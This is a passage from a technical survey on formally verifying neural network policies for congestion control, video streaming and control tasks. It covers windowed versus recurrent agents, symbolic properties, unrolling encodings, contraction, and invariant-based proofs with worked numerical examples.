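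Suppose a round trip on some link takes 40 milliseconds when the buffers are empty, and the smoothed round-trip time is 100 milliseconds throughout the window. Packets must then be waiting in the buffers for about 60 milliseconds. If a normalized delay of 1 stands for 80 milliseconds, the small-delay box contains only delays of 20 milliseconds or less, so every history in it is impossible. This will happen often, because the verifier checks the large-delay and small-delay properties at the same step with the same measurements, which can normally fit only one of the two boxes.

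The small-delay property also has no condition on packet loss, so Orca may not lower its data limit when delays are low, even if half of all packets are being lost. Eliyahu and colleagues, by contrast, required Aurora to lower its rate when loss was heavy and latency was low.

### From a box of delays to a reward

Canopy bounds the network's output on a box using abstract interpretation, which computes with sets of values instead of single values. It stores each set as a box with a centre c and a deviation e for every number. A layer with weights M turns the centre into M·c, plus any constant terms, and the deviation into |M|·e, where |M| contains the absolute values of the weights. Activation functions such as ReLU never decrease, so the verifier only has to apply them to the two ends of each interval. The last layer yields an interval for a, which Canopy combines with Cubic's current limit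 to get an interval for the new data limit.

That interval contains every result the network can produce from the box, but it is often too wide. Suppose two neurons both pass on the same delay, which lies between 0 and 0.2, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. The verifier represents each of the two neurons by a centre of 0.1 and a deviation of 0.1. When it subtracts, the centres cancel but the deviations add, so it computes a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

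Yang, Saxena and colleagues reduce this error by cutting the box into five pieces during training and 50 during evaluation. In the example, a piece with delays from 0 to 0.04 gives a range of only −0.04 to 0.04. But cutting doesn't remove any impossible histories, because the pieces together still make up the whole box.

Coverage also depends on which inputs are cut. Halving the range of each delay in a window of ten would produce 1,024 pieces, so five pieces can cover the box only if most delays keep their full range. If each piece instead confined all the delays to the same narrow slice, a history with both very small and moderate delays would not be in any piece, and the check would miss it. The *C3* paper states that the pieces cover the whole box but doesn't specify which inputs are cut.

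The verifier calculates what share of the output interval meets the requirement, because a plain pass or fail would give the training algorithm little to learn from. If the data limit must not fall, and its computed change lies between −2 and +6 packets, the share is 6/8, or 0.75. The average of the shares for the two delay properties becomes an additional reward. In the best-performing model, it counts for 25% of the total, and Orca's original reward for high throughput, low delay and low loss makes up the rest. The extra checks slowed training from about 30 epochs per second to 6.

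The evaluation used 22 patterns of changing bandwidth, four of them from real networks. A step counted as certified if all 50 pieces met the requirement. For large delays, 50–66% of Canopy's steps were certified, 2.2 to 3.6 times Orca's rate. For small delays, 62–71% were certified, 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's rate. A second model, trained on the noise property, had 44–70% of its steps certified, compared with less than 5% for Orca.

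In actual transmissions with large buffers, Canopy's 95th-percentile delay was 29–78% lower than Orca's, but its use of the available bandwidth was 7.5% lower on the real networks. When the researchers added 5% noise to the delays, Orca's use of the link fell by up to 18%, while that of the noise-trained model fell by no more than 2%. Ordinary training doesn't produce these properties as a by-product. As Orca's reward rose during training, its score on the two delay properties fell.

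An uncertified step does not necessarily violate the property, since the interval may be too wide or the history that violates it may be impossible. Certifying a step proves the property only for histories with exactly the five statistics measured at that step, so the certificate does not apply if the throughput is even slightly different. The percentages therefore describe the controllers' behaviour along 22 bandwidth patterns, and even 100% would not prove the property for other connections.

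### Comparing two histories in one query

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, aim for proofs that don't depend on a recorded run. They distinguish point properties from symbolic ones. For a point property, the user chooses a concrete input and specifies which action is acceptable there. For example, Pensieve must not pick its highest bitrate when the buffer is nearly empty and past throughputs have a certain low value. A symbolic property leaves both the input and the action open, for example that higher throughput should never lead to a much lower bitrate, whatever the bitrate was.

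They classify whiRL's checks as point properties, which is a little unfair because whiRL's Aurora queries let all 30 inputs vary within ranges. The more important difference is that the user of a symbolic property only needs to know how the action should change when the input changes, not the right action for any input.

Formally, a symbolic property requires that for every input x in a set X, and every change s within given bounds,

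f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

where π is the policy, f compares the two actions and d is the tolerance. For a robustness property, every input may change by up to ε in either direction, and f is the size of the difference between the actions. For a monotonicity property, only selected inputs may change, all in one direction, and f measures how far the action moves the wrong way.

Their tool, diffRL, places two copies of the policy in one query. Unlike in unrolling, the copies represent two versions of the same moment, so the second window is not a shifted form of the first. In the first copy, each input may take any value in its range, so the histories form a box. Each input to the second copy is constrained relative to the matching input in the first. If the property concerns throughput, for example, the second copy's throughput entries may be up to 0.01 higher than the first's, and all other entries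 must be equal.

Pensieve chooses the bitrate with the highest output, and solvers work best when the query specifies in advance which output that is. diffRL therefore creates a separate query for every pair of choices that would violate the property. With six bitrates and a forbidden drop of three or more levels, there are six such pairs: from the fourth level to the first, from the fifth to the first or second, and from the sixth to the first, second or third. If all six queries return UNSAT, the property holds.

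### Which dependencies the query keeps

In all three case studies, Zangooei and colleagues describe the first history using only ranges, but their formulation also allows linear constraints between entries. Their example is a sender that should lower its rate when the latest bandwidth measurement is lower. If a user wants to exempt histories in which bandwidth had been rising until then, the query must require at least one earlier measurement to be no higher than the one before it. This requirement is a set of comparisons joined by "or".

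This constraint selects the histories that the requirement applies to. The same method could also exclude impossible histories whenever the relation between their entries is linear. For example, the relation is linear for Aurora's latency measurements once the interval length and the minimum latency are fixed.

The changes between the two copies can break dependencies too. One Aurora property lets each latency ratio fall by up to 0.01 while the gradients stay the same. Equal reductions preserve the differences between the ratios, so the ratios fit the gradients as well as before. But if only the middle ratio falls, the second history contains a dip that the gradients don't reflect. For a window of three, two linear equations requiring equal reductions would prevent this. A dip of 0.01 is small enough to be measurement noise, though, and the box for the first history allows far larger contradictions.

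### Results for Pensieve, CMARS and Aurora

The researchers gave each query ten minutes and used several solvers. They also varied the size of the box. At "60% coverage", each input can take only values in the middle 60% of its range, and at 100% it can take any value in the range.

For Pensieve, they checked two networks, with 128 and 64 neurons per layer, at several points in training. One property required that higher throughput not cause a large drop in bitrate, and another required the same for a fuller buffer. A third required that small input changes not move the bitrate by three or more levels. At 60% and 80% coverage, the solvers settled most queries, mostly finding that no violation exists. At 100%, many queries timed out. In the larger network, violations of the throughput property became rarer with training, but a few remained at the end, and some queries changed from UNSAT to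 SAT after further training. The smaller network got almost the same reward and had about 45% fewer timeouts on the throughput property.

CMARS, which divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users, has no window of past observations, so its results cover ranges of current conditions and summary statistics. They show that a policy can react sharply within a box. In one counterexample on a lightly loaded network, changing the inputs by at most 0.001 raised the allocation from 3 to 29 of 30 units.

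For Aurora, Zangooei and colleagues used a network retrained with a window of three, which cut its inputs from 30 to 9. A violation was a clear switch from raising the rate to lowering it after the share of acknowledged packets rose or the latency ratios fell by up to 0.01. The robustness property ruled out switches in either direction after small changes to any input. At 70% coverage, all three solvers proved all three properties. At 100%, the mixed-integer solver found a violation of each, and the other two timed out.

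With nine inputs, a box that covers 70% of each input's range has only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the full box's volume. The excluded part includes ordinary histories. A latency ratio can't be below 1, and the share of acknowledged packets is 1 when nothing is lost. If the ranges end at these limits, the 70% box excludes every window in which even one interval had minimum latency or no loss, so the proof doesn't cover an idle link. For Pensieve, if the ranges begin at 0, the same trimming removes the padded histories at the start of a video.

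### What one decision implies for a whole run

If the set X contains every realizable history, a proof about one decision covers every step of every run, so unrolling adds nothing. The proofs for Aurora at 70% coverage don't meet this condition if an idle link is outside the box, because good performance alone can then take a connection's history out of the box.

Violations may still be spurious. Aurora's property violations at 100% coverage could come from an idle link or from a window whose gradients contradict its latency ratios, and the published results don't show which.

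Zangooei and colleagues suggest narrowing the bounds to rule out a counterexample that seems uncommon or shows desired behaviour. But an uncommon history can still occur, so excluding it may cause the verifier to miss a real violation. Narrowing a bound also removes every history beyond the new limit, not just the counterexample. If an impossible history combines a high throughput with a long download time for a small chunk, lowering the upper limit on throughput removes it, but also removes every real history from a fast connection. A constraint on the combination would keep those real histories.

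Proofs that compare two histories also may not cover the later steps of a run. Suppose noise changes one measurement by less than ε and the policy's action changes by less than the tolerance. The action affects the next measurements, so at the following step the two histories may differ by more than ε, and the property no longer applies to them. Canopy's noise property allows a 1% change in the data limit at each decision. If each decision multiplied the previous limit and the noise always changed the limit in the same direction, the limits in two runs could differ by a factor of two after 70 decisions without violating the property.

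## Recurrent agents unrolled from a known initial memory

A windowed policy takes the history as part of its input, so a range of histories is easy to state. A recurrent policy takes its newest observation and a hidden state, and a range for each number in the hidden state doesn't correspond to any recognizable set of histories. Most work on verifying recurrent agents avoids this problem by starting every run at a reset, when the software sets the hidden state to a known value, usually zeros. The observations then determine every later hidden state.

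### Encoding the hidden state

Write h(t) for the hidden state just before observation o(t) arrives, so that h(0) is the value at the start. A query over k steps contains one vector of variables for each hidden state and ties neighbouring vectors together by

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))

For a window, the corresponding link is the shift constraint, which only copies numbers from one place to the next. Here the link is the learned function f. In a simple recurrent network with ReLU it has the form

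h(t+1) = ReLU(W·h(t) + V·o(t) + b)

where W and V are matrices of learned weights and b is a vector of learned constants. Every hidden unit therefore adds a choice between two linear cases at every step.

Mixed-integer solvers usually represent this choice by the "big-M" method. Suppose a unit computes y = ReLU(s), and s always lies between a negative number L and a positive number M. With a variable δ that is either 0 or 1, four linear constraints are enough:

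- y ≥ s
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ s − L(1 − δ)
- y ≤ M·δ

If δ is 1, the first and third constraints make y equal to s. If δ is 0, the second and fourth make y equal to 0, and the first then requires s to be 0 or negative. L and M must be true bounds. If M is too small, the constraints exclude hidden states that really occur, and the query may miss a violation. If M is much too large, the answer is still correct, but the search usually takes longer.

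These bounds depend on the start set. After a reset to zero, one can compute them step by step using the range of the observations. A free start is harder because hidden states made of ReLU units have no upper limit. Whoever writes the query has to choose a limit for h(0) and justify the assumption that no run exceeds it. Networks that use the hyperbolic tangent don't have this problem, since their hidden values all lie between −1 and 1.

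### From separate networks to shared variables

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, presented the first method for verifying agents controlled by recurrent networks. They set the network's initial memory, h(0), to zero. Their tool, RNSVerify, converts the recurrent network into a feed-forward network, which has no memory and instead receives all observations up to a given decision at once. Existing encodings for feed-forward networks then apply.

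Observations that the network needs only in later layers have to pass through the earlier ones. Akintunde and colleagues tried two ways to carry them. "Input on start" multiplies every observation by its weights in the first layer and carries the results forward. "Input on demand" carries the raw observations and multiplies each one in the layer that needs it. In their experiment, an observation had two numbers and the hidden state had 16, so "input on demand" carried two numbers per observation instead of 16.

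The procedure adds a separate feed-forward network for every decision, and each one recomputes the hidden state starting from the first observation, so eight decisions need 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the hidden layer. A query about one decision had 336 constraints with either input on demand or input on start. For eight decisions, input on demand had 6,181 constraints and input on start had 13,881.

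In the experiment, the agent had to keep a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right with a fixed force. The pendulum started upright or tilted up to π/64 to the right, either at rest or moving right. Akintunde and colleagues checked whether it could be more than a given angle to the left of upright after one to eight steps. With input on demand, every query finished within 32 seconds, while with input on start, queries took up to 693 seconds. In one counterexample, the pendulum started upright and at rest, and the agent pushed left three times in a row until the pendulum had tilted 0.046 radians to the left. The agent's memory starts at zero in this run, which is realistic if the software resets the agent. The motion is less certain because the solver used a neural network that approximates the pendulum, but replaying the three pushes in the original simulator would check it.

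Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, removed the repeated computation. Their encoding also unrolls the policy, but the constraints for h(t+1) refer directly to the variables for h(t), so eight decisions need eight copies of the hidden layer instead of 36. It also handles several recurrent layers and allows a set of initial hidden states instead of a single vector.

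### Environment and memory as one system

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) builds on this encoding to verify systems with one or more agents. As before, a state is a pair (s, h) of an environment state and a memory, but h now contains the hidden states of all the agents. Requirements combine linear inequalities about the environment with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "after t steps". If every such term has a time limit and all parts of the system are piecewise linear, an algorithm can always decide whether the system meets the requirement. The number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps.

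A run may start in any environment state from a set S₀ with any hidden state from a set H₀. H₀ can be a single vector, a box or any other set that linear constraints can describe. If the memory is reset at the start of each run, these pairs are exactly the possible starting points, because every initial environment state occurs with the same memory.

Pairing every state in S₀ with every memory in H₀ allows too many starting points for a run that begins later. Suppose a landing craft can't observe its own velocity and has to infer it from successive positions. If S₀ contains craft drifting left and craft drifting right, H₀ must contain the memories that belong to both. The start set then also pairs a craft drifting left with the memory of one drifting right, and violations that depend on such a pair are spurious. A single constraint on s and h together could exclude these pairs and would be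 easy to encode, but it is hard to find out which pairs occur.

### A memory of one number

Hosseini and colleagues illustrate their methods with a network whose memory is a single number z, initially 0. At every step it receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and computes

y₁ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z' = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z)

where z' is the next value of z. The requirement is that z is at most 2 after three steps.

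The fastest of their methods, bound propagation through time, calculates a lower and an upper bound for every quantity and uses the bounds from one step as the starting range for the next. Here y₁ lies between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, so y₁ − y₂ is at most 1. The upper bound on z is therefore 1 after the first step, 2 after the second and 3 after the third. This proves that the requirement holds for two steps but doesn't show whether it holds for three.

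The bounds are too high because the calculation treats y₁ and y₂ as independent. It combines y₁ = 1 with y₂ = 0, but y₁ is 1 only for the input (0, 1), where y₂ is also 1. Each step adds the same error to the memory.

The exact method, recursive mixed-integer programming, keeps these relations. To write the constraints for step t, it first writes those for step t − 1, and so on back to the start set. The solver then looks for the largest value z can take after three steps. With three ReLUs per step, the query has nine 0-or-1 variables.

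A third technique, adaptive splitting, uses the quick bounds to simplify the exact query. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, y₂ is always equal to x₁ + x₂ and needs no 0-or-1 variable, so six of the nine remain. We can solve the rest by hand:

- If x₂ ≥ x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = (x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₁.
- If x₂ < x₁, then y₁ = 0 and y₁ − y₂ = −(x₁ + x₂).

Neither result can be positive, so z stays at its initial value of 0, and the requirement holds after any number of steps.

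### Benchmarks, horizons and times

Hosseini and colleagues ran experiments on four simulated tasks. In three of them, Lunar Lander, Pendulum and Cart Pole, the agent observes positions or angles but no velocities, so it needs memory. The implementation tried bound propagation first and then the exact method with adaptive splitting, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per query.

| Task | Recurrent layers | Requirement | Steps | Outcome |
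|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Two of 32 units | Tilt within a limit after t steps | 1 to 10 | All queries answered, the slowest in 553 seconds |
| Pendulum | One of 10, one of 20, or two of 10 | Eventually upright | Up to 20 | 9 of 12 searches finished, the slowest in 2.4 hours |
| Cart Pole | One of 16, one of 32, or two of 16 | Cart always near the centre, pole always within a limit | Up to 9 | 10 of 12 searches finished, the slowest in 2.1 hours |
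| Simple Spread, with two or four agents | Two of 8 units per agent | First agent reaches a landmark and stays, or keeps returning to one | Up to 9 | Time grows almost exponentially with the number of steps |

On Lunar Lander, the combined method can be compared with older encodings. Akintunde and colleagues' encoding, which uses separate feed-forward networks, took 7,972 to 8,649 seconds for five steps and timed out at six. Hosseini and Lomuscio's direct encoding took 78 to 84 seconds for five steps and 1,392 to 2,241 for ten. The combined method took 396 to 553 seconds for ten. Hosseini and colleagues describe the speedup over the direct encoding as roughly tenfold, but their times at ten steps give a factor of 3.5 to 4. Bound propagation alone answered all the queries for one and two steps, one of the three for three steps, and none for more than three.

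The unlimited guarantees for Cart Pole rest on invariants, but the results for the policy with 32 units seem inconsistent. Hosseini and colleagues report a proof that the pole always stays within π/40, which implies the same for every larger limit. Yet the search for an invariant at π/20 stopped at depth 8 without finding one, which under the published algorithm means that it found a violation.

For Pendulum, the method refutes "eventually upright" by searching for a loop in which the pendulum is never upright. Both the environment state and the hidden state must recur. The published algorithm computes the set of states reachable after each number of steps and reports a loop as soon as two of these sets overlap. But two different runs can also produce an overlap. For example, if the vehicle has a window of two positions and starts at 0 or 2 with a true history, the state with window (0, 2)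 occurs at the start of one run and after one step of another, although no run visits it twice. A correct check has to compare two states of the same run. The implementation probably does this, because otherwise it would have reported loops almost immediately instead of searching up to 20 steps.

Hosseini and colleagues don't state which H₀ they used in these experiments. It was probably zero, the value after a reset, because their worked example and the work of Akintunde and colleagues both start from zero. If so, the Lunar Lander results cover only the first ten decisions after a reset.

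In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) compute exact sets of reachable states without building an unrolled network. They store each set as a hybrid zonotope, a shape defined by linear equations over continuous and binary variables. The computation still grows with time, because every ReLU that could be either active or inactive adds one binary variable at each step. To limit this growth, a user can keep only the most influential ReLUs exact and approximate the others.

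Zhang and Xu's method also works backwards, from a set of unsafe states to the initial states that lead there. But they assume that all hidden states are zero at the start, so this test shows that an initial state is safe only for an agent that has just been reset. They add that the method extends easily to other initial values. This is true of the computation, but it doesn't settle which values to use.

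### When the initial memory is free

Hosseini and colleagues consider their one-number network only from z = 0. Two variations not in their paper show how a recurrent memory behaves when its initial value is left free.

First, suppose z can start anywhere between 0 and 3 and the network is unchanged. If z = 3 and the inputs are (0, 0), then y₁ and y₂ are both 0 and z stays at 3. The inputs can be (0, 0) at every step, so the solver finds a violation of "z is at most 2" at every depth. If the software resets z to 0, this violation is spurious, and adding steps never removes it. A window of n observations, by contrast, would retain none of its initial contents after n steps.

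k-induction can still prove this particular requirement. Its inductive step assumes that the first state is good, so z is at most 2, and z never rises. The step therefore returns UNSAT at k = 1. But suppose the agent accelerates whenever z + x₂ is above 3.5, and the requirement is that it never accelerates. After a reset, z is 0 and the sum is at most 1. In the inductive step, the solver can hold z at 3 for k good states with inputs of (0, 0), and then choose (0, 1). This leaves z at 3 and brings the sum to 4, so the step returns SAT for every k.

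For the second variation, change the update to

z' = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + 0.5z)

Since y₁ − y₂ is never positive, the new z is at most half the old one. If z starts anywhere between 0 and 3, it is at most 1.5 after one step and 0.75 after two. Both requirements hold from every such start as long as the query ignores the first state, so the verifier doesn't need to know how the software initializes z.

### How fast a hidden state forgets

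The factor of one half is an example of a general condition. Suppose that for any two hidden states h and g and any observation o,

‖f(h, o) − f(g, o)‖ ≤ λ·‖h − g‖

with the same λ below 1 throughout, where ‖·‖ measures the size of a vector. Each step then shrinks the difference between two memories by at least the factor λ. If both receive the same observations, their difference after t steps is at most λᵗ times the initial one. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call such a network stable, and other researchers call it contracting.

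A simple recurrent network with ReLU or hyperbolic tangent activations is stable if its recurrent weight matrix W shrinks every nonzero vector. Miller and Hardt also give a sufficient condition for LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network whose gates control what it keeps in memory, but they describe this condition as fairly restrictive.

How long an initial memory matters depends strongly on λ. Bringing two memories that are 3 apart to within 0.01 of each other takes 9 steps if λ is 0.5, 55 if it is 0.9, and 568 if it is 0.99. With λ = 0.9, ten steps are guaranteed only to reduce the difference to 35% of its initial size. The longest exact queries for Lunar Lander had ten steps, so contraction helps at such depths only if λ is small.

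Some definitions are weaker. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) multiplies the bound by a constant τ, giving τ·αᵗ. With τ = 10 and α = 0.9, this stays above 1 for the first 21 steps, so two memories may move apart before they converge.

Miller and Hardt also prove that a contracting network behaves almost like a policy with a window. Suppose it starts from zeros and reads only the last k observations. Its hidden state then differs from that of the full network by at most ε if

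k ≥ log(C / ((1 − λ)·ε)) / log(1/λ)

where C is the largest size of an observation multiplied by the network's sensitivity to observations. With C = 1, λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this gives 66 observations.

A contracting network forgets quickly, so it can't have long-term memory. In the T-shaped maze, the trace of the cue would shrink at every step of the corridor. Miller and Hardt compared ordinary and contracting networks on four text and music tasks, none of which involved control. The simple recurrent networks did about equally well in both forms. Contracting LSTMs matched ordinary ones on music but did clearly worse at predicting words, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 113.2 instead of 95.7.

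None of the networks that Miller and Hardt trained without constraints was contracting, so an engineer can't assume this property. But some designs guarantee it. The form of recurrent equilibrium networks enforces contraction throughout training, according to *BoBDeLaN* (2026), which uses them for robot control. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) derives a contracting version of the GRU, another common gated network.

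The restriction to "the same observations" matters because two agents with different memories may act differently and then receive different observations. *BoBDeLaN* therefore gives separate bounds for forgetting the initial state and for sensitivity to differing inputs. Even a memory that forgets completely can have a lasting effect on the environment, as when a false first reading left the vehicle stopped at 9.

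### When a reset start is wrong

A reset start is correct if the software resets the memory, the query uses the value that the software writes, and the requirement concerns only the steps after the reset. Software often resets the memory to zeros, but *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) calls this a naive choice and discusses learned initial values as an alternative. If an agent starts from a learned vector, H₀ has to contain that vector.

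Some agents carry their hidden state from one episode into the next. The second episode then begins with an ordinary environment state but a leftover hidden state, and a query that starts from zeros doesn't cover this case. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that without regular resets, unfamiliar observations could damage the hidden state irreparably, and adds that researchers have paid little attention to this effect. In the one-number network, such damage would be a value of 3 that persists as long as the inputs are (0, 0).

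If the program restarts in the middle of a run, as Pensieve's server might, H₀ is correct, but S₀ must also include mid-run environment states.

The most common problem arises when a requirement concerns an agent that has been running for some time. A query that combines a mid-run environment state with a memory of all zeros describes an agent that has just lost its memory. Researchers often train recurrent agents on short sequences cut from the middle of recorded runs, so they face the same problem. *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) describes three options: start each sequence from zeros, store the hidden state with the recording, or use a "burn-in", in which the network first processes part of the sequence without learning from it. Starting from zeros can make the first few outputs highly inaccurate. Stored states and burn-in are still in use, for example in *Recurrent Off-Policy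 Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025), where a context of 160 steps serves much the same purpose as a burn-in.

*Tuning the burn-in phase in training recurrent neural networks improves their performance* (2026) shows the effect on artificial data. Without a burn-in, the error from the zero initial state led training towards networks that forget quickly, which reduced long-term accuracy. A burn-in of at least 12 steps brought the outputs close to those of a reference network with the best possible initial state.

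Both remedies have a counterpart in verification. An engineer can record pairs of environment states and hidden states during real runs and use them as the start set. Every recorded pair is realizable, but the recordings will miss others, so an UNSAT answer covers only runs that start from the recorded pairs. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also samples hidden states from the trained policy, but uses them to estimate the probability of a violation.

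A query with a burn-in would start at a reset, run the agent for b steps without checking the requirement, and then check the requirement over the next k steps. If the model of the environment is exact, every memory at the first checked step is realizable. But the query needs b + k copies of the policy and covers only the first b + k steps after a reset, so it excludes an agent that has been running for an hour. With a practical limit of ten copies, a burn-in of six steps leaves only four to check.

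## Computing which memories can occur

To cover an agent that has been running for an hour, which a short burn-in can't do, one can look for a set R of pairs (environment state, memory) that meets two conditions:

- Every pair in the start set belongs to R.
- One step of the system from a pair in R always leads to another pair in R.

Such a set is an invariant. No run can leave it, so it contains every pair that can occur. If R also contains no bad state, the requirement holds for runs of any length. Each of these checks covers at most one step of the system, so a single copy of the policy is enough.

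Suppose the memory is a single number h that starts at 0, and each observation o, between 0 and 1, changes it to

h' = h/2 + o

The requirement is that h never exceeds 3. The range from 0 to 2 proves this and is an invariant, because halving 2 and adding 1 gives 2 again. The range from 0 to 1 is not an invariant, since h = 1 can lead to 1.5. The range from 0 to 10 is an invariant, but it contains values such as 7, which violate the requirement although h never reaches them. An invariant that is too large therefore produces the same kind of spurious violations as a free start.

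R may also have to preserve relations between numbers. For the vehicle with a true history, a suitable R contains all moving vehicles at position 8 or below whose two window entries differ by exactly 2, and all stopped vehicles at 8 or below. Separate ranges for the two entries can't prove that this vehicle is safe. The tightest ranges that fit the true starts are −2 to 6 for the previous position and 0 to 8 for the current one, but they admit the window (6, 7.3). The policy then computes 7.3 + 2.6 = 9.9 and doesn't brake, so the vehicle moves to 9.3. The ranges have to grow to include the next window, (7.3, 9.3), and then they also admit (7.3, 8.1), from which the vehicle moves to 10.1 and collides.

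Checking a proposed set is fairly easy, but finding one is harder, especially when the memory is a hidden state and nobody knows which relations its values satisfy.

### Bounds that depend on the time step

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) proposed using invariants instead of unrolling. The invariants give every memory unit a lower and an upper bound that change with the time step t.

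The running example is a network with one memory unit m, initially 0. At each step it computes ReLU(m + x) from an input x between −3 and 3, outputs the result and stores it as the new m. The query is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. The proposed upper bound on the stored value at step t is 3(t − 1).

To use this bound, Jacoby and colleagues cut the recurrent connection and turn m into an ordinary input. They add t as another input and require that

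1 ≤ t ≤ 5 and m ≤ 3(t − 1)

The resulting feed-forward "snapshot network" represents one unspecified moment of the run. Its output is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is at most 15, so the query returns UNSAT. A query about 500 steps would use a network of the same size.

The proof is valid only if the bound m ≤ 3(t − 1) holds at every step. It holds at t = 1, where both sides are 0. For later steps, a query on the same snapshot network checks whether, given m ≤ 3(t − 1), any input can make the new value of m greater than 3t. If the query is UNSAT, the bound carries over from each step to the next.

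The tool, RnnVerify, also looks for the bounds itself. For a single memory unit, it tries bounds of the form α(t − 1) and adjusts the slope α by binary search, raising α if the solver can't prove the bound and lowering it if the bound holds but is too weak to prove the requirement.

The search is harder when a layer has several units, because their bounds depend on each other. In one of the paper's examples, the new value of unit 1 is at most the sum of both old values plus 3. With slopes of 8 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2, the new value of unit 1 is at most 8t − 5, which is within its bound of 8t. But unit 2 can become positive, so its slope has to rise, say to 2. The new value of unit 1 can then be as large as 10t − 7, which exceeds 8t from the fourth step on. RnnVerify therefore uses a mixed-integer solver to choose all the slopes of a layer together.

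Straight-line bounds work well for a memory that keeps accumulating its inputs but poorly for one that levels off. For the rule h' = h/2 + o, the smallest valid slope is 1, since h can reach 1 after one step. At step 20 the bound allows a stored value of 19, although the real value is below 2. The bound is tight enough to prove that h stays at or below 3 for five steps but not for six.

Jacoby and colleagues saw the same effect in experiments with six speaker-recognition networks they trained, each with about 220 neurons and two to eight memory units per recurrent layer. For each query, they repeated one of 25 fixed inputs for 2 to 20 steps and allowed every number in it to vary by up to 0.01 at each step. They required that the second-ranked speaker not overtake the speaker originally ranked first.

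RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries, with a median time of about 5 seconds, and left the other 931 undecided. Success depended heavily on the number of memory units. RnnVerify proved every query for the two networks with two units per recurrent layer. For the network with eight, it proved all 25 queries for two steps, five for three steps, and only two for each longer duration. Long sequences added little time. On a smaller network, RnnVerify settled a query over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, whereas the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues had not finished after 24 hours.

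None of these networks was a control policy. A speaker-recognition network's output doesn't affect the next piece of audio, so bounds on the memory alone may be enough. An agent's actions affect its later observations, so the invariant has to relate the memory to the environment. Separate bounds would allow a landing craft that drifts left to have the memory of one that drifts right.

### Growing one set and shrinking another

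Hosseini and colleagues look for invariants that consist of such pairs. Their algorithm follows two sets at once.

The growing set begins with the starting pairs. In each round the algorithm computes every pair that the system can reach in one more step and adds it to the collection. If one of these pairs is bad, the requirement fails. If a round adds nothing new, the collection is an invariant, and in fact the smallest possible one, since it contains exactly the pairs that can occur. (The published listing tests pairs only from the first step onwards, so a user has to check the starting pairs separately.)

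The shrinking set starts with every pair of an environment state and a hidden state. In each round, the algorithm replaces the set with all its successors. Because the first set contains every pair, each new set lies inside the one before. After t rounds, the set still contains every pair the system can be in after t or more steps, but it may have lost many impossible pairs. If it contains no bad state, and the growing set contained none before step t, the requirement holds forever.

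For h' = h/2 + o, the growing set never stops expanding. Its upper end goes from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2 without reaching it. By contrast, if the shrinking set starts as the range from 0 to 8, its upper end falls to 5, then 3.5, then 2.75, so three rounds prove that h never exceeds 3.

The reverse happens in the one-number network from the previous section, where a memory of 3 can persist indefinitely. The memory stays at 0 after a reset, so the growing set closes immediately, but the shrinking set always contains 3.

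Impossible environment states can also persist. A crashed vehicle at position 12 stays there, so this state remains in the shrinking set no matter how many rounds the algorithm runs. k-induction avoids this because it considers only runs whose first k states are good.

The shrinking set also needs a suitable initial limit on h. If h could be any non-negative number, half of it plus 1 could still be arbitrarily large, and the set would hardly shrink. The initial range must also be closed under the system's step. The range from 0 to 8 is closed, but the range from 0 to 1 would exclude real memories such as 1.5, which would make the proof invalid.

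Both sets can be exact or approximate. Approximate sets take less computation and still give valid proofs. However, a bad state in an approximate growing set may be spurious, so the algorithm must return "unknown" instead of reporting a violation.

### Loops, and the limits of any algorithm

An invariant can prove that something bad never happens. To refute a requirement that something good eventually happens, Hosseini and colleagues search for a lasso, a run that loops back to an earlier pair without passing through a good state.

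A lasso search needs exact sets. Suppose every observation in the example is 1. From h = 0, the memory takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, never repeating. A fast method might enclose the value after one step in the range 0.7 to 1.3 and the value after two steps in 1.2 to 1.8. These ranges overlap, so a search on them could report a loop at 1.25, which the memory never reaches. Even with exact sets, the two matching pairs must come from the same run, for the reason given in the previous section.

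A lasso search can also miss a violation with this memory. The requirement that h eventually reaches 2 fails, but no run contains a loop for the search to find. The interval [0, 2) is an invariant, which proves that h never reaches 2.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can settle every question of this kind for runs of unlimited length. The proof uses an earlier result that recurrent networks can carry out any computation a computer program can. It places such a network in an environment that returns the network's last action as the next observation. Deciding whether the action ever exceeds a certain threshold is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which is undecidable. The algorithm for invariants therefore stops after a set number of rounds if it has found neither a proof nor a violation.

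The theorem assumes numbers of unlimited precision. A deployed network has finitely many hidden states, so a computer could in principle enumerate them if the environment is also finite. But 32 hidden units with 32 bits each have up to 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations of values.

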